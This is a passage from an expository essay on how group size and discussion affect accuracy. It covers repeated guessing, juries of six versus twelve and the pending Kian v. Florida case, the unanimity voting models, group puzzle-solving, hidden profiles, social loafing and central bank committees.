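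The limit is low because each person has a lean of their own. Someone who misjudges the depth of the glass will probably misjudge it again next week. The guesses of one person share that error, but the next person has a different lean, so averaging across people reduces it. Let P be the variance of these personal leans, and W the variance of the noise between one person's guesses. Averaging endless guesses by one person removes W and leaves P. Averaging single guesses from n people leaves (P + W)/n. The two are equal when

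n = 1 + W/P.

The lean that everyone shares is the same on both sides, so it cancels. In the casino data, P was about twice W, so n was about 1.5. If one person's guesses varied as much as different people's leans do, n would be 2.

Averaging two guesses from the same person helped more when the person waited between them. When people entered both guesses at the same time, averaging reduced the squared error by 16% to 18%. When the guesses were more than five weeks apart, the reduction was about 30%, because the correlation between the guesses had dropped from over 0.8 to about 0.5. Players decided for themselves when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways, and *Measuring the crowd within again* found no benefit from delay. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that, with learning excluded, even unlimited guesses from one person with very long waits between them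 would be at most as accurate on average as one guess from each of two people.

Everyone in this contest could see the same glass. In most real decisions, people have different information, so asking a second person should help even more. A second guess from the same person is most useful when nobody else knows enough to give an opinion.

### Seeing other people's answers

All these averages work best if people don't copy each other. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues let people see others' estimates and then revise their own. The estimates moved closer together, but the group didn't become correspondingly more accurate.

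Suppose three people guess 80, 100 and 150 when the true value is 100. Their mean is 110. If each moves halfway towards the mean, the guesses become 95, 105 and 130, and the mean is still 110. The range has halved, so the group looks much surer, although its average is no more accurate. The individual guesses have improved overall, as their root-mean-square error has fallen from 31 to 18. The discussion therefore helps someone who relies on a single member, but not someone who averages all the guesses and may be misled by how closely they agree.

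The average does change if some people move more than others. If the person who guessed 150 was unsure and drops to 110 while the others stay put, the mean becomes 97, which is closer to the truth. But if that person is a respected leader and the other two move halfway to 150, the mean rises to 130. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola made this argument in 2017 in reply to Lorenz and colleagues. In their experiments, groups became more accurate when all members had equal influence. When one central person influenced everybody else, the group moved towards that person's answer, whether it was good or bad.

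The effect of central influence also depends on how the first estimates are spread, so the structure of the network is not enough to predict the result. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) found this in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, a reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 people. The casino contest suggests why. Nearly nine in ten guesses there were closer to the truth than the mean, so a crowd that copied one person picked at random would usually have improved on its mean.

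Hiding other people's answers has worked well outside the laboratory. Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) describes experiments on Estimize, a website where users predict companies' earnings, in which researchers could randomly vary what users saw before posting their own estimates. The data covered 2,516 users and 2,147 earnings announcements by 730 firms. Estimize reported that the estimates people made blind were "unequivocally better".

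### Small groups that talk first

In these experiments, people saw numbers but couldn't ask for the reasons behind them. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment, run from the stage at a public event in Buenos Aires, in which people could talk. The 5,180 participants in the auditorium had 20 seconds to write an answer to each of eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight, while a sixth person wrote the answers down. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again, alone.

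The main results come from the 280 groups with complete records, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. Each group answer took five people an extra minute. Including their first answers, the four groups spent about 27 minutes of combined working time on a question, compared with 467 minutes for the 1,400 individuals.

A single group's answer, however, was no better than the average of its five members' first answers, and two groups were no better than ten individuals. The advantage appeared only with three or more groups. Discussion seems to have reduced the error that people across the auditorium shared, while making the groups differ more from one another. Averaging several groups removes the noise from those differences. The evidence that discussion reduced shared error is fairly weak (p = 0.03), but the greater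 spread between groups is consistent with it.

People's individual answers also improved after the discussion, with 31% less error on average. Members of the same group now shared errors, so it was better to average one person's answer from each of several groups than everyone's answers from a few groups. The average of five revised answers from five different groups was more accurate than the average of all the first answers in the auditorium. Having a second try doesn't explain the improvement by itself, because on the four questions that the groups hadn't discussed, averaging the second answers reduced error by less than 3%.

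To find out how groups reached agreement, Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 students in 20 groups and asked them afterwards. The students rated how much each of several methods had contributed, from 0 to 10:

| How the group agreed | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sharing arguments and reasoning together | 7.7 |
| Following people who sounded confident in the discussion | 6.4 |
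| Discarding estimates far from the average | 5.3 |
| Following people who had first reported high confidence | 4.9 |
| Averaging the estimates | 4.2 |
| Following people least willing to change their minds | 2.5 |

People may like to think they reasoned together when they really followed the most confident speaker, which got the second-highest rating. But the researchers also simulated seven simple rules, including averaging, taking the median and following the most confident member. The real groups in the auditorium gave more accurate answers than any of the rules, so something in the discussions helped beyond mechanically combining the first guesses.

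The average of four groups from the student experiment also beat the average of all 5,180 first answers from the auditorium. The students discussed the same four questions, though, so this doesn't show that the method would work on others. Navajas and colleagues compared the groups with the crowd's mean after removing extreme guesses, and the crowd's median might have been harder to beat. In an NPR article carried by Delaware Public Media (2018), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo pointed out that both experiments used only general-knowledge questions. The participants also had no reason to mislead each other, unlike colleagues arguing over a budget. Each group met for only a few minutes, so we don't know from this experiment whether longer discussions would have helped more.

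## Juries of six and juries of twelve

A jury also discusses a question before answering it, often for hours, and the law sets its size. English and American criminal juries had twelve members for centuries. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees "an impartial jury" in criminal cases without giving a number, and in *Williams v. Florida* (1970) the US Supreme Court let Florida try serious crimes with six jurors. The Court treated twelve as a historical accident and held that a smaller jury is acceptable if it does the job as well, which made jury size a question for researchers.

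*Brief of Steven G. Calabresi, Shari S. Diamond, Phoebe C. Ellsworth* (Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) breaks that test into five parts. A jury has to represent a cross-section of the community, discuss the case effectively, protect its minority from undue pressure, find the facts reliably and reach sound verdicts. The Court decided that six people could do all this about as well as twelve. Calabresi, Diamond and the other professors, twelve in all, think the Court misread its evidence and want it to overrule *Williams*. Several of them did much of the research they cite, so they aren't neutral, but some of their main complaints are easy to check.

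### How the Court read its evidence

The Court relied on a few "experiments" with small juries, mostly in civil cases. Hans Zeisel, who had helped run the largest study of American juries, objected in 1971 that these were mainly reports of what judges, clerks and lawyers thought of small juries.

The Court also expected the difference in community representation to be negligible. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and a court draws jurors at random. The chance that all six jurors come from the other 90% is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so 47% of six-person juries include at least one member of the group. With twelve jurors, that chance falls to 0.9¹², or 28%, so 72% of juries include at least one member. The group could be a race, an occupation or people who hold an unusual opinion.

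Lawyers and judges reject some potential jurors, so real juries aren't random samples. But Diamond and colleagues (2009) found large differences in 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, where 25% of the people called for jury service were Black and 8.1% were Hispanic. We can compare their results with what random draws would give:

| Juries with no member of the group | Found | Expected from random draws |
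|---|---|---|
| Black jurors, juries of six | 28.1% | 17.8% |
| Black jurors, juries of twelve | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Hispanic jurors, juries of six | 66.3% | 60.2% |
| Hispanic jurors, juries of twelve | 40.4% | 36.3% |

The Court reasoned that pressure from the majority depends on the proportion of jurors on each side, so a lone juror facing five others is in the same position as two facing ten. It cited Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. But Asch had found that people made only about a quarter as many mistakes when one other person answered correctly as when everyone else was wrong. The pressure is therefore much easier to withstand for two jurors against ten than for one against five. In the 10% example, a jury of twelve has a 34% chance of including at least two members of the group, compared with 11%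 for a jury of six.

In *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), the Court refused to allow juries of five. By then there was much more research, and the Court accepted that smaller juries may discuss cases less effectively, reach less consistent verdicts and leave out minorities more often. It also accepted that they deadlock less often, which tends to hurt defendants. *Brief for Petitioner* (Eisinger, Petillo and colleagues) points out that the Court admitted it could see no clear line between five jurors and six. Much of the research compared six with twelve, so it counted against *Williams* as much as against juries of five, but the Court kept *Williams*.

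One study the Court cited gave a reason not to allow fewer than six jurors. The political scientists Stuart Nagel and Marian Neef modeled jury errors, counting the conviction of an innocent person as ten times as bad as the acquittal of a guilty one. In their model, the best jury size was between six and eight, which supports the decision in *Ballew* but not juries of twelve. The result depended on assumptions about how often defendants are guilty and how jurors vote, which nobody could check against real verdicts.

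### What changes with twelve jurors

Saks and Marti (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size*, combined the 17 studies they could find that compared juries of six and twelve, covering 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors. Larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups, deliberated longer and failed to reach a verdict more often. They may also have remembered testimony more accurately. Calabresi and colleagues mention one advantage of smaller juries, that members share the speaking time more evenly.

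None of these findings measures whether larger juries reach more accurate verdicts. Researchers rarely know whether a real defendant was guilty, so they can't score verdicts as they can chess moves or diagnoses. Long discussions can be repetitive, and a deadlock may protect an innocent defendant or delay the conviction of a guilty one. Better memory should help, but we don't know how many verdicts it would change.

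Verdicts from real courts are also hard to compare if the parties choose the size of the jury. Zeisel and Diamond raised this objection in 1974 to a study in New Jersey, where the parties in civil cases could request twelve jurors and tended to do so in larger disputes. Differences between the cases could therefore hide an effect of jury size or create a false one, just as slow chess moves look bad because players take longer over difficult positions.

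The statistician Bruce Spencer (2007) found a way to estimate the accuracy of verdicts without knowing who was guilty. He used criminal trials in which the judge had also privately recorded a verdict. Judges and juries agreed in 77% of cases. If both are right equally often and their errors are independent, each must be right about 87% of the time, since 0.87² + 0.13² is roughly 0.77. But judge and jury hear the same witnesses, so they probably share some errors. Shared errors increase agreement without increasing accuracy, so the true figure is likely to be lower than 87%. Spencer didn't compare juries of different sizes, so his estimate doesn't show whether twelve jurors do better than six.

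There is good evidence that a jury's membership affects its verdict. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2012) studied felony trials in Florida, where most juries have six members. The makeup of the pool of people called for a trial varies largely by chance. Juries drawn from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person. If chance changes verdicts in similar cases, some of those verdicts must be wrong, even if we can't say which. This is probably the best argument that a more representative jury would be more accurate.

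Twelve jurors should also be more consistent than six, but consistency can improve much more than accuracy. Suppose a jury's damages award were the average of what its members would give, and the members' errors had a correlation of 0.3. Going from six to twelve members would reduce the typical variation between juries hearing the same case by 29%. The award's typical error would fall by only 7%, because most of the remaining error is shared among jurors.

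### What discussion adds

Real juries deliberate rather than average their members' opinions, but they usually reach the verdict that most jurors favored on the first ballot. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reconstructed the first ballot in 225 criminal trials from interviews with jurors. In 146 of them, the first ballot was split but had a majority. The jury reached the majority's verdict in about 87% of those trials, reached the minority's in about 4%, and failed to agree in about 9%.

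A review by Dennis Devine and colleagues (2001) of 45 years of research likewise found that the initial majority prevails about nine times in ten. In experiments reviewed by Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr (1988), mock juries that started out evenly split were more likely to acquit than to convict, probably because the rule about reasonable doubt makes acquittal easier to argue for.

Discussion still matters, because jurors often talk before their first ballot and some may have changed their minds by then. In a study of felony trials in Kentucky, Marla Sandys and Ronald Dillehay (1995) found that juries discussed the case for about 45 minutes on average before voting. The majority may also win because the evidence favours it. But the longer discussion after the first ballot rarely reverses the result, so a jury's verdict is much like a vote among people who have seen the same evidence, as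 in the revised version of Condorcet's theorem.

Discussion has a larger effect when jurors have to choose an amount of money. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman (2000) tested this with more than 500 mock juries, each made up of six people eligible for jury service. The cases involved injured people suing companies. Each juror first decided alone how much the company should pay as punishment, and then the six had to agree on an amount.

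The juries usually awarded more than the median of their members' first answers. In 27% of cases, the award matched or exceeded the highest amount any member had first proposed. Schkade and colleagues think that arguments for a larger award are easier to make. A juror can always call for a higher figure to make a big company feel the punishment, while one who wants a lower figure may seem to be excusing the company.

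When jurors rated how severe the punishment should be on a scale from 0 to 8, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. This is called group polarisation. After discussion, a group tends to hold a more extreme version of the view its members already leaned towards. One common explanation is that when most members lean one way, most of the arguments they hear support that side. Members may also move further in that direction to win the others' approval.

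Nobody knows the right punitive award, so we can't call the higher awards errors. But discussion also made awards less predictable from one jury to another, and at least some of that variation must be error if similar cases deserve similar awards. In the Buenos Aires debates, averaging several groups' answers evened out such differences, but each court case has only one jury. Taking the median of the members' private answers would have given more consistent awards, though jurors couldn't then have corrected each other's misunderstandings.

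### Can unanimity convict more innocent people?

American juries must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that this rule can make innocent defendants more likely to be convicted if jurors think carefully about when their vote matters.

In their model, each juror gets a private impression of the case and then votes once, without discussion. Suppose the impressions are independent and right 80% of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and every juror wants to convict only if guilt is at least 90% certain. Suppose also that one juror on a jury of twelve has the impression that the defendant is innocent. If conviction must be unanimous, her vote affects the verdict only if the other eleven all vote guilty. If they are voting according to their impressions, eleven impressions of guilt against her one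 of innocence make the odds of guilt about a million to one, so she should vote guilty despite her own impression.

If every juror did this every time, though, the votes would carry no information. Jurors therefore settle into a pattern in which those with an impression of innocence vote guilty only some of the time. Using Feddersen and Pesendorfer's equations, that share is 27% on a jury of six and 58% on a jury of twelve. The results are worse for the larger jury:

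| Votes needed to convict | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 0.53% | 61% |
| 12 of 12 | 0.69% | 65% |
| 4 of 6 | 1.7% | 10% |
| 7 of 12 | 0.39% | 2% |

Doubling the jury from six to twelve makes both kinds of mistake more common if the verdict must be unanimous. Under a simple majority rule, jurors have no reason to vote against their impressions, and doubling the jury makes both kinds much rarer. A jury of twelve convicts fewer innocent people under majority rule than under unanimity, but a jury of six convicts more.

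Peter Coughlan (2000) replied that real jurors talk before they vote. If they all want the same verdict once they know the same facts, nobody has a reason to hide an impression. They can take an informal poll, see whether at least seven of the twelve impressions point to guilt, and then all vote the same way. A unanimous jury that does this makes no more mistakes than the majority jury in the last row of the table, and twelve jurors again do better than six. Coughlan also pointed out that when a real jury can't agree, the result is usually a mistrial, whereas in the original model a single vote for innocence acquits the defendant.

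This solution works less well if jurors disagree about how much doubt is reasonable. A juror who would convict at 60% certainty may exaggerate the evidence of guilt to persuade colleagues who want 90%. David Austen-Smith and Feddersen showed in 2006 that when jurors are unsure of each other's standards, requiring unanimity can make honest discussion harder than majority rule does.

Laboratory experiments support parts of both arguments. Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (2000) gave groups of three or six people private clues about which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Under unanimity, many people did vote for the equivalent of conviction when their own clue pointed to innocence. But the groups made fewer wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the prediction. When Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011) let groups talk freely,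 people mostly shared their clues honestly, the voting rule made much less difference, and decisions improved.

Coughlan's reply is more relevant to real juries because jurors talk to each other. But even when they talk honestly, the table exaggerates what twelve jurors can achieve, because it assumes their impressions are independent, and people who hear the same witnesses don't form independent impressions.

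### Kian v. Florida

The Supreme Court is now reconsidering *Williams*. A six-person Florida jury convicted Hamed Kian of practising as a chiropractor with a suspended licence, and he argues that he had a right to twelve jurors. The Court agreed on 15 June 2026 to hear his case. The Court's docket, *Hamed Kian, Petitioner v. Florida* (2026), lists oral argument for 13 January 2027.

Kian's lawyers rely mainly on history. Eisinger and colleagues argue that when the states ratified the Sixth Amendment in 1791, people understood a jury to have twelve members. They also rely on *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), in which the Court used the same kind of historical reasoning to require unanimous verdicts in state trials for serious crimes. As a fallback, they argue that *Williams* was also wrong about how well small juries work.

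Several supporting briefs give the research more attention. Calabresi and colleagues devote most of theirs to it. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2026), a legal advocacy group, cites Saks and Marti, and the libertarian Cato Institute's *Kian v. Florida* summarises findings that larger juries deliberate more thoroughly and remember evidence better. Eisinger and colleagues go further and claim that *Williams* increases the risk of convicting innocent people. That may be true, but nobody has directly measured the accuracy of six-person and twelve-person juries in comparable real cases. The evidence for the claim comes from statistical models and from findings about jury membership and discussion.

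In *Brief in Opposition*, Uthmeier, Terenzio and Mollica (2026) defend the smaller juries by emphasising that the Court approved them more than half a century ago. Florida has also warned that a strictly historical test could bring back juries made up only of male landowners. Kian's lawyers reply that later constitutional amendments forbid such discrimination. In *Juries in flux*, Parisi and Singh count 28 states that have reduced the size of their juries over the last 125 years. But 44 states still guarantee twelve jurors to people charged with serious crimes, and Florida uses twelve when the defendant could face the death penalty. If the Court accepts Kian's historical argument, it can require twelve jurors everywhere without deciding whether twelve reach more accurate verdicts than six.

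## Groups that work on a problem together

Researchers can test groups on problems with known answers and compare the results with those of people working alone. How much extra members help depends largely on the kind of problem. If members can check an answer, whoever finds the right one can usually convince the others, so each new member gives the group another chance of finding it. If nobody can show which answer is right, groups tend to settle on whatever most members thought at the start.

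### Breaking a code

In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues gave 760 students a code to break. Each letter from A to J stands for a different digit from 0 to 9, and the aim is to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible. On each trial, the solver proposes a sum in letters, such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters. The solver then guesses the value of one letter and learns whether the guess is right.

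Suppose the answer to A + B is DG. Two different digits add to at most 17, so D must be 1. Longer sums can reveal more. The ten digits add to 45, so someone who asks for the sum of all ten letters learns which letters stand for 4 and 5. Few people think of this, but anyone can follow it once somebody explains it.

Laughlin and colleagues compared each group with the best of the same number of people working alone. This is a demanding standard, because a group that simply followed its ablest member would only equal it. Groups of three, four and five beat it, proposing more complex sums and needing fewer trials. *Three-person groups best for problem-solving* (Jarrett, 2006) reports that pairs did no better than the best of two individuals. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

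Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, gave 90 students the same kind of puzzle, with a limit of ten trials. They counted a failure as 11 trials.

| Who solved the puzzle | Average number of trials |
|---|---|
| One person | 9.7 |
| Best of two people working separately | 8.9 |
| Two people working together | 8.9 |
| Best of three people working separately | 8.5 |
| Three people working together | 6.7 |

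Groups of three seemed to check their ideas better. Sixty percent of individuals and 53% of pairs wasted a trial on a sum whose answer they could already have worked out, compared with 20% of groups of three. Groups of three also did well if just one member was good at maths, whereas pairs with one such member did no better than individuals. Wiley and Jensen suggest that a third person makes it more likely that someone will challenge a proposal, but this explanation is less certain than the result because they had only ten groups of three.

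These scores count trials, and a group spends more working time on each trial than one person does. A group of three that needs 6.7 trials uses about 20 person-trials, roughly twice as many as one person needs. The group is worth having if each trial is expensive, like a laboratory experiment, but it is a poor way to save labour.

The best group size may also differ for other puzzles. *Fluency Flexibility and Originality as a Function of Group Size* (2026) describes a 1927 study by South in which committees of three were more efficient on abstract problems and committees of six on concrete ones. In 1952, Taylor and Faust found that groups of four solved more problems than pairs, which could happen even if groups stop improving at three members.

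### One right member can be enough

Groups have an even larger advantage on a logic problem that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Most people pick the A alone, or the A and the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 doesn't need to be turned over, since no letter behind it could break the rule.

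Only about 10% of people solve the Wason selection task alone, as Sperber and Mercier note in *Reasoning as a social competence*. When David Moshman and Molly Geil had students discuss it in groups of five or six in 1998, 70% to 80% of the groups got it right. If one person in ten can solve the problem, a group of six has only a 47% chance of including someone who can. So some groups must have worked out the answer during the discussion, even though no member had it at the start.

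In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier followed individual members through a discussion of another puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. Most people say that we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married.

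Among 87 Swiss students, 22% got this right alone and 63% after discussing it in groups of three to five. In 11 of the 22 groups, at least one member had the right answer beforehand, and all 11 adopted it. In five of those groups, a single student persuaded others who all agreed on the same wrong answer. Three more groups found the answer although every member had started out wrong. (Trouche and colleagues left out one group that had a right member but decided that widowers might be neither married nor unmarried.)

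Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins", and it changes what extra members contribute. If each person has a chance p of solving the problem alone, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n people solves it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is the group's coverage. With p = 22%, we can compare it with the accuracy of a majority vote among the same people:

| Members | Someone has the right answer | A majority has the right answer |
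|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 53% | 12% |
| 5 | 71% | 7% |
| 11 | 93% | 2% |

Adding people makes a group much more likely to solve the puzzle if the members discuss it, but much less likely if they only vote. The returns still diminish when truth wins, meaning that one member who finds the answer can convince the rest. The second member raises the group's chance of success by 17 percentage points, the fifth by 8, and the eleventh by less than 2.

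### Why good arguments win

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber attribute these results to a difference in how people produce and judge reasons. In a 2018 interview with Prosocial World, they say that people produce reasons in a "biased and lazy" way but judge other people's reasons much more objectively and demandingly. Someone thinking alone mostly produces reasons for an answer they already like, but in a discussion, each member's reasons have to withstand the others' scrutiny.

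Trouche and colleagues tested this without discussion. They asked 42 students the three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, including the one about the bat and the ball, then showed them a short printed argument by an earlier participant. Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases, while students with the right answer who read an argument for a wrong one switched in none of 35. A printed argument has no confident tone of voice, so the students must have been responding to its content.

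The puzzle about Paul and Linda gave a similar result online, where 39% of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer changed their minds. The researchers then altered the puzzle so that "we can't tell" became the right answer and the same argument was no longer valid, and only one of 26 people was persuaded by it.

In 2016, Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues tested the other half of the explanation, that people are less critical of their own reasons. People gave answers and reasons for several logic problems and then judged what looked like another participant's reasons. For one problem, the researchers secretly showed them their own reasons. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument they had given minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it if it was bad.

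A confident member can still prevail over one with a good argument. In a 1997 experiment by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek, pairs solved easy maths problems. When the more confident member was right, all 24 pairs adopted that member's answer, and when the more confident member was wrong, seven of 12 pairs still did. Trouche and colleagues had chosen puzzles on which nearly everyone who gives the right answer understands why it is right, but on a multiple-choice question, a member may have guessed correctly and be unable to explain the answer.

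Explanation seems to matter in larger groups too. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when members could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion helps when members want the same outcome but disagree about something, because without disagreement nobody has a reason to examine the arguments.

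Discussion works better on such problems than most people expect. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on Wason's card selection task. Most of them, including specialists, underestimated the groups.

### When each member knows something different

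A committee choosing between job candidates has no proof to find, but it has another possible advantage, because its members may know different facts. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, showed how easily a group can waste that advantage. In an example based on theirs, there are seven reasons to hire Anna and four to hire Ben, all equally strong. Everyone on the committee knows all the reasons for Ben but only some of the reasons for Anna:

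| | Reasons known for Anna | Reasons known for Ben | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Ben |
| Second member | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Ben |
| Third member | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Ben |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Anna |

Before any discussion, each member knows three reasons to choose Anna and four to choose Ben, so they would all vote for Ben. They can discover that Anna is better only by sharing the facts that each of them alone knows. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. It leads them all to the same mistake even though no two members have the same set of facts.

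Stasser and Titus tested real groups with three imaginary candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. In some groups of four, every member read everything. In the rest, each member read only two of the best candidate's good points, but the four members together had all eight. The researchers warned everyone that other members might have information they lacked.

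When everyone had all the facts, 15 of 18 groups (83%) chose the best candidate. When that candidate's good points were scattered among the members, only seven of 38 groups (18%) did, and all seven included at least two members who had preferred that candidate from the start. In one version with scattered information, discussion increased support for a particular weaker candidate from 61% of students to 75%. With full information, support for the best candidate rose from 67% before discussion to 85% afterwards.

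Stasser and Titus offer two reasons. People tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact that many members know has more chances to come up. Suppose each member who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A fact that only one member knows then comes up 30% of the time in a group of any size, while a fact that everyone knows comes up 66% of the time in a group of three and 94% in a group of eight. Each member of a larger group also has less time to speak, so 30% is probably an overestimate there.

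After the discussion, members of the groups with scattered facts remembered more good points about the winner, most of which they had read beforehand. They hadn't learned noticeably more of the facts against the winner.

### Bigger groups and hidden profiles

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in 2012. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, their main result was that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the facts. The figure probably compares odds. If so, when 80% of fully informed groups make the right choice, about a third of hidden-profile groups do.

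Larger groups, such as those with eight members instead of three, typically talked longer and spent a greater share of the discussion on facts everybody already knew. They didn't necessarily bring out more of the facts that only one member had, and they didn't reliably decide better. The heart-rate study's own groups, which had three to six members, also did about equally well regardless of their size or how long they talked.

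Longer discussion should help a group if it brings out facts that only one member knows. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts that all three members knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that only one member knew. Repeating the shared facts may still have made members feel better informed.

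Groups can do better if they expect a definite answer. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Garold Stasser and Dennis Stewart gave groups a murder mystery with the clues divided among the members. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the murderer, and others believed they had too little and would have to judge who was most likely. The first groups found the murderer more often, although all the groups had the same clues. A group trying to solve a case has a reason to keep looking for a missing clue after most members agree, while a group comparing opinions can stop there.

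Although a hiring committee can't make its answer checkable by pretending that it is, it can have each member write down what they know about every candidate before anyone states a preference. In the example above, the three lists would together show seven reasons for Anna, and nobody would have to remember to mention them.

### Effort, coordination and waiting to speak

In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed that a group's actual performance equals what its members could achieve minus its process loss. Process loss includes the failure to pool facts, poor coordination, and members not trying as hard.

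The best-known early evidence is from Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who studied how hard men pulled on a rope, alone and together, in the 1880s. His figures let us work out how much each extra man added:

| Men pulling | Pull per man, compared with pulling alone | Total pull, in men pulling alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 93% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 85% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 77% | 3.1 |
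| 6 | 63% | 3.8 |
| 7 | 56% | 3.9 |
| 8 | 49% | 3.9 |

In Ringelmann's figures, the eighth man added nothing to the total pull. The percentages fall so evenly that Ringelmann may have smoothed them, and we can't tell from them whether the men pulled less hard or pulled at slightly different moments.

Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins separated these two explanations in 1979 by asking students to shout as loudly as they could. The students wore blindfolds and headphones, so the experimenters could make someone who was shouting alone believe they were in a group. In real groups of six, each person produced 36% as much sound as when shouting alone. People who shouted alone but believed that five others were shouting with them produced 74% as much. Lower effort therefore accounts for 26 points of the 64-point shortfall. Poor coordination, including sounds that cancelled each other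 out, accounts for most of the rest.

Psychologists call the drop in effort social loafing. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* points out that it has typically appeared where members share responsibility, so that nobody can single out one person for a failure. In later experiments by the same three psychologists, it largely disappeared when people believed that the experimenters could measure each person's shouting separately. Shouting is a long way from making a decision, but a member of a large committee can just as easily leave the reading to somebody else. (Teams of AI agents can also check their work less carefully than a single agent does, as a later section describes.)

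The advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, claiming that people think of far more ideas in a group than alone. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe (1987) reviewed 22 experiments that compared groups with the same number of people working separately, counting duplicate ideas only once. In 18 of them, the people working separately produced more ideas. The other four, which all used pairs, found no difference.

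Diehl and Stroebe then ran their own experiments to find out why. Making people individually accountable for their ideas helped a little, so loafing was a small part of the explanation. Fear of criticism also played some part. *Fluency Flexibility and Originality as a Function of Group Size* mentions Gibb's earlier finding that people felt more inhibited about contributing as their group grew.

The biggest cause was that only one person can talk at a time. In the decisive experiment, people sat in separate rooms and spoke their ideas into a microphone. Some had to wait whenever a light showed that another member was speaking, and they produced about half as many ideas as people who could speak whenever they liked. While people wait, they may forget an idea, decide it isn't worth mentioning, or rehearse it instead of thinking of another.

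Each new member makes the others wait longer to speak. In a 20-minute session, four people have an average of five minutes each to speak and ten people have two, while ten people in separate rooms have 20 minutes each. So an extra member adds much less to a meeting than to a set of people working separately. People who write their ideas down don't have to wait. These experiments mostly counted ideas, but a company usually needs only one good idea. A group might still be useful for choosing among ideas that its members thought of separately.

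### Committees that set interest rates

Most central banks now leave interest rates to a committee. Setting rates falls between a logic puzzle and a matter of opinion, because nobody can prove a decision right at the time, but its effects on the economy show up later. To study such decisions, Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the economist John Morgan had Princeton students run a simulated economy, alone and in groups of five.

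The students set the interest rate for 20 simulated quarters and tried to keep unemployment at 5% and inflation at 2%. Each quarter, they started with 100 points and lost ten for every percentage point that either figure was off target. With unemployment at 6% and inflation at 2.5%, for example, they would score 85. They lost another ten points if they changed the interest rate. At some unannounced moment, government spending changed and pushed the economy off course. The students had to notice this among random fluctuations and respond, while avoiding unnecessary rate changes.

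In a second task, they drew balls from a computerised urn that began with equal numbers of red and blue. At an unknown point, the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and they had to say which colour had become more common. They lost a point for each draw they took after the change.

*Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2001) found that groups did only a few percent better than individuals, by almost exactly the same margin in both tasks. The students alternated between playing alone and playing in groups, so practice is unlikely to explain the difference. Requiring groups to decide unanimously rather than by majority made practically no difference.

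The groups were also no slower, contrary to the common view of committees. But Blinder and Morgan measured speed by the number of quarters or draws before a decision, not by elapsed time. A group may have talked for much longer between quarters. For a central bank, the number of quarters matters more, since an extra hour of discussion does little harm compared with reacting three months late.

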